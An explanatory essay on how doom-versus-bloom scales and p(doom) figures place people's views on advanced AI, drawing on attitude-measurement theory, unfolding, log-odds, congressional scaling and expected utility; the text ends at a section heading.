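# Doom-versus-bloom scales and what they can say about people's views on advanced AI

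## What is a doom-versus-bloom scale?

A doom-versus-bloom scale places people's views on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) on a single line from catastrophe to flourishing. Such scales take several forms. Researchers and executives quote a p(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Writers sort the people in the debate into camps such as "doomers" and "bloomers", and pollsters ask the public whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited.

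### The Doom or Bloom website

The most literal doom-versus-bloom scale is Doom or Bloom, a 2026 website that places more than forty public figures between those two words. The list opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is further along, as are Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, Barack Obama, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is placed far toward bloom. Visitors can take an assessment to map their own worldview and compare it with those of the public figures.

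It is unclear who made the site, how it sets the public figures' positions, and whether any of them answered the questions themselves. Most of them probably did not. Each has a profile with a user name, often the person's handle on X, but the site keeps their portraits in a folder called "personas", and it seems unlikely that Obama, Mark Zuckerberg and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, all filled in a web questionnaire. It is safer to assume that a person or a language model estimated the positions from public statements.

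Other projects are more open about this choice. *AI discourse analyzed*, a study of who has influence in online arguments about AI, used an AI system to read people's tweets, search the web and infer a rough p(doom) for each account. The chart in Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* includes only numbers that people stated themselves, and Globaia removed any figure it could not trace to the person's own words. This stricter rule excludes everyone who has never stated a number. Inferring p(doom) makes it possible to include anyone, but it attributes a model's guess to the person.

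The home page of Doom or Bloom shows the label "Civilizational change" just before the words "Doom" and "Bloom". The label may be the title of a single line that runs from change for the worse to change for the better. Or it may name a second axis, for how much AI will change civilization at all. Willison (2026), in *The AI Compass*, describes a quiz of that name with 29 questions and 30 possible archetypes. Its chart clearly has two axes, because its four sides are labelled good, bad, overhyped and transformative. "Civilizational change" comes with only one pair of opposites, which suggests that it is a title, but this is not enough evidence to call the whole site one-dimensional. The answer matters most for people who doubt that AI will have much effect, such as the writer Ed Zitron, whose name comes directly before Hinton's.

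### The number: p(doom)

p(doom) is the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, so a p(doom) of 10% means one chance in ten. Usually people have in mind an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part covers futures in which humans survive but lose control of what happens to them for good. Two further terms describe the kind of AI that might do this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

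The term seems to come from a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years it was shorthand, and something of a dark joke, among the forum's regulars and some AI researchers, until it reached the newspapers in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and soon afterwards Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology. In July Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern machine learning, told an interviewer that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

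Bengio also explained roughly how he reached his number, which few people who state a p(doom) do. He put a 50% chance on AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade and, if it did, a more than 50% chance on AI, or people using it, turning the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives a little over 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate.

Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom), though newcomers might think he invented it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post whose writer had thought so, reproduces his complaint. He had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to be listening, they began swapping p(doom) figures instead. He thinks both habits serve the same psychological role. He would rather hear what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent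 extinction.

A second wave of attention came in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public note that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical history of the community around Yudkowsky, Duncan (2026) told readers new to the subject that they had probably heard of it because of this note. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a similar view, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

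By then p(doom) was "suddenly mainstream", Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*. Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, was not sure why Hubinger's post had drawn such a strong reaction, since insiders had said similar things for years. He suggested that one reason might be that it followed an AI-powered break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also quoted Hinton, who had told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

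News outlets began to publish guides to the AI debate for newcomers. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, written for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) described a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. These views could still fit on a single scale, but someone has to show that they do.

### Labels and poll questions

Many people describe their view with a word instead of a number, but the two are connected. *Varieties of doom*, another essay that circulated on LessWrong, describes how a p(doom) above 10% at some point came to make someone a "doomer", on the theory that a risk that high already settles what to do about AI. The essayist used to answer 12%, which was high enough for the label, but rejected the theory and was never sure what "doom" covered.

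The label for the end opposite doom varies. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, divides people into doomers and boosters. The columnist then makes a joke about age and declines a place on the scale by joining the "Boomers", who are older, jaded about the AI revolution and "tangent to that spectrum".

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has a fuller set. In *Superagency* (2025), a book he wrote with Greg Beato, he describes four groups:

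- Doomers fear that superintelligent AI may destroy humanity.
- Gloomers are critical of AI and of the doomers too. They worry about nearer harms such as lost jobs and disinformation, and they want governments to regulate.
- Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, are hopeful but want developers to go carefully, releasing systems to the public in steps and learning from what happens.
- Zoomers expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms and want developers to have a free hand.

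These groups can be roughly ordered from fear to enthusiasm, but the differences between them are of different kinds. Doomers and gloomers disagree about which harm is real. Bloomers and zoomers mostly agree that AI will be good but disagree about how much caution developers owe everyone else. Hoffman's order puts zoomers beyond bloomers, so a bloomer in his sense might fall some way short of the bloom end of the website's scale.

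Pollsters have their own version of the scale. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't mention superintelligence or catastrophe, so people can answer it by thinking about their children's homework or a chatbot at the bank.

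### Three things a position can stand for

A position near the doom end may reflect a probability of catastrophe, an overall judgement of how good the future will be, or a mood. People easily shift between these meanings because someone who scores high on one often scores high on the others. But someone can also score high on one and low on another.

Suppose Ana sees a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of an age of abundance, while Ben sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of a world much like today's. If extinction scores 0, today's world 50 and abundance 100, the expected value of the future (the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is 85 for Ana and 49.5 for Ben. Ana is therefore much closer to doom than Ben on a line that shows p(doom), but closer to bloom on a line that shows overall judgement.

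The scores matter as much as the probabilities. If Ana and Ben keep the same forecasts but both score extinction as minus 1,000 instead of 0, her expected value falls to minus 65 and his only to 39.5, so their order reverses.

Amodei is a real example of Ana's pattern. In 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which makes him a doomer by the 10% rule. A year earlier, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had described how AI might defeat most diseases within a decade or so of becoming powerful enough. Whether he belongs on the left or the right of a doom-versus-bloom scale depends on which meaning the scale has.

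Doom or Bloom does not seem to rank people by probability. The table compares the order of names on Doom or Bloom's home page with the p(doom) that some of them have stated.

| Person | Place in the site's list | Stated p(doom) | Year of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1 | over 95% | undated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 3 | 70–80% | 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 5 | 10–20% | 2024 |
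| Yoshua Bengio | 10 | 20% | 2023 |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | 14 | over 90% | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 16 | 25% | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 35 | 10–20% | undated |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 38 | under 0.01% | 2024 |
| Marc Andreessen | 42 | 0% | 2024 |

At the extremes, the order of the names matches people's estimates fairly well. In between, Tegmark comes after Hinton and Bengio although his estimate is several times theirs, and Musk is thirty places closer to the bloom end than Hinton although both estimates are 10–20%. If the names are listed in the order they fall on the line, then either the positions reflect something closer to an overall judgement or some people are misplaced.

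Some of the mismatch probably comes from the numbers, which date from different years. Globaia also points out that different people who state a p(doom) are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Hinton adjusted his figure to account for other experts' opinions. Going by his own impression alone, he has said more than 50%, which would fit his place on the site better.

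Mood is the loosest of the three meanings. An illustrator who has lost most of her commissions to image generators may loathe AI and still think extinction absurd. She would be at the worried end on Pew's question and next to Andreessen on a p(doom) chart. Researchers also blur mood and probability. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of public attitudes, uses "p(doom)" in a single sentence of its abstract for both extreme negative attitudes toward AI and the probability that AI will take over the world. Someone who gives a high probability need not sound gloomy. In his post, Hubinger used what Harford called a "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" when he announced that AI could kill all humans.

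## What has to be true for one line to place people?

Psychologists have placed opinions on lines for about a century. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), L. L. Thurstone conceded that no single number describes an attitude completely. He added that the same is true of a table, yet people measure tables because it is usually clear whether they mean the height or the cost.

A doom-versus-bloom scale can work in the same way if four things are true. Everyone on the line has to have answered the same question. The answers have to put people in order, so that one person can be called closer to doom than another. The distances between people have to mean something, or nobody can say that two people are far apart. And a person's position should help predict their other views, since otherwise it is only their answer to one question.

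### The same question for everyone

Thurstone's example was prohibition, the American ban on alcohol then in force. He suggested a line for how far the law should restrict drinking, from complete freedom to a complete ban. Someone might say that prohibition has made people smoke more, or complain that the government has lost a source of revenue. Both are opinions about prohibition, but neither has a place on that line. Thurstone wanted researchers to discard such statements before they measured anything.

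Much of what people say about AI resembles the remark about smoking. "Data centres use too much water" has almost no bearing on whether AI will end in catastrophe, but it is a negative opinion about AI, so anyone who infers a public figure's position from posts and interviews may well count it toward doom.

Stated p(doom)s are cleaner, but people who give one may be answering different questions. Suppose one person gives 20% for human extinction and another gives 20% for things going very badly. They would share a point on the line, but extinction is only one way for things to go very badly. The first person's probability of things going very badly must therefore be at least 20%, and is probably a good deal higher.

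### Putting people in order

Now suppose that everyone answers the same question, and a fuller one than p(doom). Each person gives the probability of three futures: catastrophe, which scores −100, little change, which scores 0, and flourishing, which scores +100. A person's average is then 100 times the probability of flourishing minus 100 times the probability of catastrophe. (As before, other scores would give other averages.)

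| Forecast | Catastrophe, or p(doom) | Little change | Flourishing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Probably little change | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| Certainly little change | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Dee | 30% | 0% | 70% | +40 |
| Eve | 20% | 80% | 0% | −20 |

The top three forecasts all average 0, so a line that shows averages puts them at the same point, although their p(doom)s are 50%, 10% and 0%. As with Ana and Ben, the order of Dee and Eve depends on which line is used. Dee is nearer doom than Eve by p(doom) but nearer bloom by average.

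This happens because a forecast over three futures contains two separate numbers. The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who knows two of them can work out the third, but nobody can work out two from one. p(doom) and the average can also serve as the two numbers. Dee's p(doom) of 30% and average of +40 together show that she gives flourishing 70% and little change 0%, but nobody could work out her average from her p(doom) alone, or the reverse. A forecast over ten kinds of future would contain nine separate numbers.

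One line can still order people if they all give little change the same probability. Each extra percentage point on catastrophe then comes out of flourishing and lowers the average by two, so p(doom) and the average put everyone in the same order. Among people who are sure that AI will transform the world, for example, a p(doom) of 30% always goes with an average of +40, and 50% always goes with 0. The reversals come from putting people like Dee, who rules out little change, on the same line as people like Eve, who thinks it 80% likely. Whether one line can order people therefore depends on how real people's forecasts differ, which is an empirical question.

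### Coombs's test

Clyde Coombs, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed a test for this in the 1950s that uses only rankings, not probabilities or scores. In *ABCD Animation*, an online demonstration, Gonzalez retells one of Coombs's early examples, in which people rank cups of coffee that contain from zero to four teaspoons of sugar. Someone who likes two teaspoons best will rank that cup first, then the cups with one and three in either order, then the cups with zero and four in either order.

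Gonzalez compares this to an infant's mobile. If you tie five numbered papers along a string and pick it up at a person's favourite amount, called their ideal point, the papers hang in the order of that person's ranking. A researcher starts with a set of rankings and has to recover the string, which Coombs called "unfolding".

Suppose a researcher asks people to rank Reid Hoffman's descriptions of doomers, gloomers, bloomers and zoomers by how closely each matches their own view. There are six ways to rank the first three groups. If those groups lie on a line in that order, only four of the six rankings can occur, because nobody on a line can be furthest from the middle option and so nobody can rank gloomers last. Van Blokland-Vogelesang explains this for any three options in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (1993). With all four groups, 8 of the 24 rankings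 are possible. In general, a line allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! ways to rank n options.

Someone could plausibly have a ranking that breaks the rule. For example, a man who dreads superintelligence and is certain it is coming might rank doomers first and zoomers second, because zoomers at least share his belief in how powerful AI will be. He might then rank bloomers third and gloomers, who worry about disinformation, last. This ranking does not fit any point on Hoffman's line.

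Some people's rankings will always fail to fit the line, so researchers need to allow for error. Van Blokland-Vogelesang compares each person's ranking with every ranking that a line allows, counts the pairs of options that are in the opposite order, and keeps the smallest count. The best line is the one with the lowest total of these counts across everyone. For the man who dreads superintelligence, the smallest count is three pairs out of six, and a pure doomer's ranking and a pure zoomer's ranking tie for it. His answers therefore don't show which end of the line to put him at.

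The test is weak when there are few options. A person who ranked Hoffman's four groups at random would pass one time in three. With six options, only 32 of the 720 possible rankings fit a line, so a random ranking would pass less than 5% of the time.

Agreement between opposites is not always evidence against a line, however. Yudkowsky and Andreessen would presumably both disagree with the statement "Governments are regulating AI about right", Yudkowsky because he finds the rules far too weak and Andreessen because he finds them too strict. Standard scaling methods assume that agreement with a statement rises or falls steadily from one end of the line to the other, so this shared answer would make the two men look more alike than they are. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) presents a model that allows people at both ends to give the same answer for opposite reasons.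 The model still uses one line, and it fitted survey answers and votes in the US Supreme Court and Congress better than the standard methods did.

### What the middle means

Thurstone put a neutral zone in the middle of his scale for people who were indifferent to the issue. Indifference is only one of the reasons someone might end up there. Take four people who all mark the midpoint between doom and bloom:

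- Fay expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet did, and it leaves her cold.
- Gus is sure that AI will find a treatment for his mother's illness and equally sure that it will end his career as a translator.
- Hugo thinks that either paradise or extinction is coming and that it is a coin toss which.
- Ida has never thought about the matter and marks the middle to get to the next question.

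Gus is ambivalent, meaning he has strong hopes and strong fears at once. The psychologists Priester and Petty (1996) illustrate ambivalence with Hamlet, who longs for death and also fears it. Recording his attitude to suicide as "neutral" would leave out both the longing and the fear.

In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed a way to tell indifference from ambivalence. He split the usual scale in two and asked people to rate only what was good about something, then only what was bad. Suppose Fay rates both her hopes and her fears for AI at 1 out of 10, while Gus rates both of his at 8. If a person's position is hopes minus fears, both are at 0. Kaplan's measure of ambivalence adds the two ratings and subtracts the gap between them. The result is always twice the smaller rating, so Fay scores 2 and Gus scores 16.

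Cacioppo and Berntson (1994), in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, made a more general case for two ratings. Using a single line between good and bad assumes that whatever raises someone's hopes lowers their fears by as much. They reviewed the research and concluded that this happens under some conditions, but that under others one feeling changes without the other or the two vary independently. News of a much more capable AI model could plausibly raise both Gus's hopes and his fears, and on a single line he would appear not to have moved.

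Psychologists still disagree about how widely the two-rating model applies. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, compared it with a rival theory that happiness and sadness are mutually exclusive opposites. *Testing bipolarity* (2024) defended the single line for pairs such as optimism and pessimism. According to the paper, researchers often define the single-line model incorrectly or too narrowly, so they wrongly expect true opposites to have a correlation close to −1 and reject the model when they don't find it. A survey finding that hopes and fears about AI were only loosely related would therefore not by itself prove that they need separate lines.

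Separate ratings of hope and fear may not distinguish Gus, who is certain of a mixed future, from Hugo, who is uncertain between paradise and extinction. Hugo might also give 8 for both, since he takes both outcomes seriously. A researcher has to ask for a forecast to tell them apart and include a "don't know" box to find Ida.

### How far apart people are

Rankings give a little information about distance as well as order. A woman who ranks gloomers first, then bloomers, zoomers and doomers is closer to gloomers than to bloomers, so she is left of the midpoint between those two groups. She is also closer to zoomers than to doomers, so she is right of the midpoint between the two ends. Both can be true only if the gap between doomers and gloomers is wider than the gap between bloomers and zoomers. A ranking of bloomers first, then gloomers, doomers and zoomers implies the opposite. If a survey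 found plenty of both rankings, people might agree on the order of the groups, but they could not all be using the same spacing.

Thurstone thought the problem of measuring attitudes centred on finding a unit, so that any two opinions one unit apart would seem to differ by the same amount. The percentage point seems to be such a unit for p(doom), but there are two reasonable ways to space probabilities, and who counts as close to whom can depend on which one is used.

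The alternative to percentage points is log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so in base 10, each increase of one unit multiplies the odds by ten. The table converts four people's stated p(doom)s to log-odds, treating Yudkowsky's "over 95%" as 95% and LeCun's "under 0.01%" as 0.01%.

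| Person | p(doom) | Odds of doom | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 19 to 1 | +1.3 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 1 to 3 | −0.5 |
| Yann LeCun | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.0 |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | none | minus infinity |

Amodei is 25 percentage points from LeCun and 70 from Yudkowsky, but in log-odds he is about twice as close to Yudkowsky as to LeCun. Andreessen is right beside LeCun in percentage points but infinitely far from everyone else in log-odds.

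Percentage points are the better unit for comparing expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 80 million expected deaths, whether the risk goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%.

Log-odds are a better unit than percentage points for measuring how much evidence separates two people. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. By the rules of probability, Amodei should go from 25% to about 77% and LeCun from 0.01% to about 0.1%. Amodei's estimate rises by about 52 percentage points and LeCun's by about 0.09, but both rise by one unit in base-10 log-odds. Evidence would have to be about 3,300 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as otherwise to bring LeCun to Amodei's number, but only 57 times as likely to bring Amodei to Yudkowsky's.

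The choice matters a lot for AI because estimates vary so widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, 88 forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. On a line marked in percentage points, most of these forecasters would clump at the left edge, and a reader couldn't tell that some of them differed by a factor of a million.

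But probably no one can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, and on a log-odds line those two answers are further apart than Amodei's and Yudkowsky's. The tournament also gave a reason to distrust very small numbers from the public. Members of the public who estimated the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the organisers asked for odds instead, with examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. A log-odds chart would show this effect of wording as an enormous difference of opinion.

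### Predicting other answers: the left-right scale

Thurstone did not claim that a person's position on his scale would predict what they would do. But people who use the left-right scale in politics usually expect it to predict something, and in the US Congress it does.

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) analysed almost every recorded vote in Congress from 1789 to 1985, more than ten million individual decisions. Their model is close to Coombs's. Each legislator has an ideal point, each vote is a choice between two other points, and the legislator usually chooses the nearer one. A legislator halfway between the two is equally likely to vote either way, and the vote becomes more predictable farther from the midpoint.

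A single line accounted for about 80% of legislators' voting decisions, and a second dimension added only about three percentage points. If you guessed that every legislator would vote with the majority, you would already be right about two-thirds of the time, and the line removes roughly 40% of the mistakes you would make that way. The line also connects issues with no obvious link. Poole and Rosenthal say that knowing a politician favours a higher minimum wage is enough to predict, fairly reliably, their views on many other subjects.

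They also considered the objection that one line might do this well even if politics had two dimensions. They calculated that one line would get only about 69% of votes right if the two dimensions were equally important and legislators made errors at a realistic rate. The line's higher actual accuracy is good evidence that congressional voting was close to one-dimensional for most of the period.

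One line placed members of Congress poorly when an issue divided the parties internally or when the parties collapsed. The main issues that divided them were slavery and civil rights. Voteview (2009), a project that publishes scores for members of Congress, describes the mid-twentieth century as having two largely independent dimensions, one separating liberals from conservatives and the other separating North from South on civil rights. The fit was worst between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist party collapsed, and in the early 1850s, when the Whig party was collapsing over slavery. Arguments about advanced AI are newer than any party, and their camps are still forming, so these unsettled years may be a better comparison than the years when one line fit well.

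A single line can fit the data well even when people's views have many dimensions. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated legislatures in which they knew how many dimensions the members' views had. When two parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the usual methods found one or two dimensions whether the true number was one or as many as fifteen, because the differences between the parties hid all other disagreements. Aldrich and colleagues suggest analyzing each party separately. When they did this for the US Senate, the evidence for a single dimension was much weaker.

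This is a serious problem for charts of famous people in the AI debate, who are often famous because they take opposite sides. A line from Yudkowsky to Andreessen will look convincing almost regardless of what the other people on the chart think. A harder test would be to take only people on the worried side, such as Yudkowsky, Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark, and see whether their order on the line predicts any of their other views.

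Ordinary people are less consistent than politicians, but a single line still describes many of them. In *Moderates* (2023), Fowler, Hill and colleagues used surveys of more than 280,000 Americans to separate three kinds of people who look moderate because they mix liberal and conservative answers. Some really are centrists, who would oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 and cutting it to $5. Some answer as if at random. Others have firm views that don't fit the line. For example, a person might want higher taxes to pay for state pensions but also want to abolish public health insurance for the elderly.

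Fowler later told Third Way, an American think tank, that a single dimension describes about 70% of respondents well. That may be too high, because in the team's model people count as fitting the line unless they answer at random or belong to one cluster with its own pattern of answers. People who are unusual in many different ways can therefore pass for centrists. Even so, Fowler and colleagues needed at least 20 policy questions per person to sort people reliably. Pew's question about excitement and concern alone cannot show which people who answer "equally" are in the middle of the line and which are off it.

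## What does a single position or number tell us?

Liron Shapira asks each guest on his podcast, Doom Debates, "What's your P(Doom)?" He grants that the answer may carry only about one bit of information, but he calls it a high-order bit and thinks it is a good place to start.

Shapira mostly wants to know whether a guest's number lies between 10% and 90%. More than a third of his guests don't give a number in that range, either because they get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense or because they name a figure like 0.1%. If exactly a third gave no number in that range, learning whether a guest did would provide 0.92 bits of information, close to the one bit in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Shapira says that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of a debate.

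*In partial defence of p(doom)*, an online essay whose writer puts the risk at about 80%, describes using a person's answer to decide what to discuss with them. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, the writer explains what the worry is. If the employee says 80%, the two can go straight to discussing what someone in that job ought to do. The writer concedes that two people who both know the arguments well have better things to discuss, such as how the world might survive.

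### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Shapira's best example is a 2025 debate he hosted, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, a physicist, wanted to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public wants it. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban. For over an hour they discussed sandwich shops, jet engines and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. It was often hard to tell how far apart they were. Ball agreed that lawsuits are a poor remedy for a disaster that kills everyone, and Tegmark had warned Shapira at the start that he and Ball might agree more than Shapira wanted.

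Shapira then asked Ball and Tegmark for their p(doom)s. Ball said "0.01% or something like that" and Tegmark said over 90%. These answers made it much clearer why Tegmark thought it reckless to wait for evidence of harm, and why Ball thought the drawbacks of a licensing system would outweigh its benefits.

But the two men had answered different questions. Ball gave the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people. Tegmark gave the chance that humans lose control if companies can keep launching superintelligence without anyone's approval, which could happen without any deaths. Tegmark had also asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count as doom, and Ball's figure did not include it. Ball later said it was "very likely" that a small group would control the state and a large underclass would have little power over its own life. If Shapira had counted that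 future as doom, Ball's number would presumably have been thousands of times higher.

Shapira missed this, although he asks the question professionally. He summed up the exchange as "0.1% versus 90%", which overstated Ball's figure tenfold and treated the two answers as conflicting. This supports a common objection to p(doom), the first in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, that the term is ambiguous and people often don't notice. Defenders reply that "I'm worried about AI" is even vaguer. That is true, but everyone can hear that "worried" is vague and so they ask what the speaker means, whereas a percentage sounds as if its meaning has already been settled.

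The example is also a poor fit for Shapira's one bit. Both men gave numbers outside the range from 10% to 90%, so they would have given the same answer to the yes-or-no question he describes. It helped instead to learn that one number was tiny and the other was not.

After the debate Shapira said that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their p(doom)s, and that if they met at 25% or 40% they would start to propose similar things. Surveys could test whether p(doom) predicts policy views in general, but Shapira's claim is doubtful in Ball's case, because someone with a p(doom) of 40% could believe everything Ball argued. Ball said he wouldn't worry about the outcome if nine judges voted on each new AI model and considered only whether it was likely to take over the world. He feared a regulator that also listened to unions and other interested groups and blocked useful models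 because they threatened jobs. He thought licensing could make people less safe and tyranny more likely.

### Numbers and words

The word "optimistic" conveys little, because it can describe someone who thinks things will go well or someone who thinks they could go well and intends to help. In the debate, Tegmark called himself "quite optimistic" minutes after giving his figure of over 90%, because he expects governments to step in.

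American intelligence officers discovered the same problem in 1951, after they had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had helped write the warning, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on those words. They hadn't noticed that they disagreed, but their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

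Asking for a number can also get an answer out of people who would rather not give one. Some AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention that they expect AI to kill them, because they have said it many times before or don't want to sound like propagandists. If asked how high the risk is, they may say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change, and few climate scientists mean that everyone will probably die. Asking for a percentage makes it much harder to give a polite but misleading answer.

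A number can also be uncomfortable for the person who holds it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he long avoided thinking about the subject, partly because of the obligations he would have to his one-year-old grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He had once similarly put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

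Yet Gowers did not need a p(doom) to act. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were high. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average, whatever the risk was to begin with.

### One number for a whole future

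So far the number has been a probability. There is also a theoretical argument that one number can sum up everything a person expects from AI, good and bad. It rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about people choosing between gambles, and it assumes that their preferences are coherent in four ways:

- Given any two gambles, they prefer one or are indifferent between them.
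- Their preferences never run in a circle.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- If they prefer A to B, they still prefer it when someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

If someone meets these conditions, we can give each possible outcome a score so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Economists call these scores utilities.

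We can find them by scoring the worst future 0 and the best 100, then asking what gamble between those two would be exactly as good as each future in between. Ana and Ben scored today's world at 50, which means they consider it exactly as good as a coin toss between abundance and extinction. Most people would presumably want much better odds before giving up today's world. If Ana and Ben wanted a 99% chance of abundance, today's world would score 99. Ana's forecast would still average 85, but Ben's would rise from 49.5 to 98, putting him closer to bloom than Ana.

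One number can't hold a forecast over ten kinds of future, but a coherent person needs only the average score of each gamble to choose between them. That average is different from p(doom), and the two rank gambles the same way only for someone who thinks every future without doom is equally good.

Putting two people's averages on the same line is also a problem, because the theorem fixes each person's scores only up to a choice of zero and unit. If the scores *u* describe someone's preferences, so do *a* × *u* + *b* for any number *b* and any positive number *a*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe temperature. Thermometer makers can check their instruments against melting ice, but nobody has a similar reference point for comparing two people's feelings about extinction.

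Suppose Jo would give up today's world only for a 90% chance of abundance and a 10% chance of extinction, while Kit would accept a 50% chance of each. The table shows their average scores on two scales that the theorem allows.

| | Jo | Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 15% | 20% |
| Chance of abundance | 85% | 80% |
| Average if extinction is 0 and abundance is 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Average if extinction is −100 and today's world is 0 | −6 | +60 |

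Jo is closer to bloom on one scale and Kit is closer on the other, even though neither has changed a forecast or a preference. A website's makers could score extinction as 0 and abundance as 100 for everyone, but that would be their own judgement about how to weigh people against each other, and it would not follow from the theorem.

We can say that Jo prefers today's world to the future she expects and Kit does not, whichever scale they use. Jo can also say that one policy would improve her expected future twice as much as another, or that her outlook has improved since last year if her preferences haven't changed. So a single number can track one person's view or guide that person's choices. Ranking forty public figures by their numbers requires a further assumption.

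Real people may not meet these conditions. Experiments since the 1950s have found that many people break the last one. Someone who would refuse any risk of extinction, however small, no matter the benefit, breaks the third, so ordinary scores can't describe that person's preferences.

### Whose evidence is in the number?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Shapira in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that he "kind of" hates p(doom), partly because people have different purposes in asking for it, and each needs a different number.

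Harms said that if you want to learn how the world works, you should ask people for a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable their evidence is if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose Pat starts at 90% by temperament, then reads about a safety technique that is three times as likely to be found if things will go well. Pat's odds of doom fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. Quinn starts at 10% and sees a worrying experimental result that is three times as likely if things will go badly, which raises Quinn's estimate to 25%. Pat's evidence is a reason to worry less and Quinn's is a reason to worry more, but anyone who hears only the two final numbers will conclude the opposite.

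Averaging people's opinions requires their inside views, meaning what each person thinks before adjusting for what others think. Otherwise the average counts some evidence twice. Suppose one researcher's own impression is 50% and four others' are 5%, which gives an average of 14%. If the worried researcher hears the others' views and moves to 14% before answering a survey, the survey's average will be about 7%, because the four have influenced it both through their own answers and through their colleague's. Hinton's public figure, which allows for other experts' opinions, would have the same effect.

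*In partial defence of p(doom)* admits that people copy each other's numbers, but says they would copy each other's opinions anyway. People can also adjust their first impressions without copying anyone. A researcher might lower their estimate after looking up how often armies have overthrown the governments that raised them, and an average should reflect that research.

Harms said that the right number for predicting how someone will behave is their outside view, the estimate they reach after taking everything into account, including other people's opinions. Shapira answered that this was roughly what he was after. He compared his question to asking for the probability that the Earth is round, as a quick check on where someone stands. That is a fair defence of a podcast host's question, but it doesn't justify averaging the guests' answers and treating the result as a measurement of the risk.

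### Probabilities of things people can change

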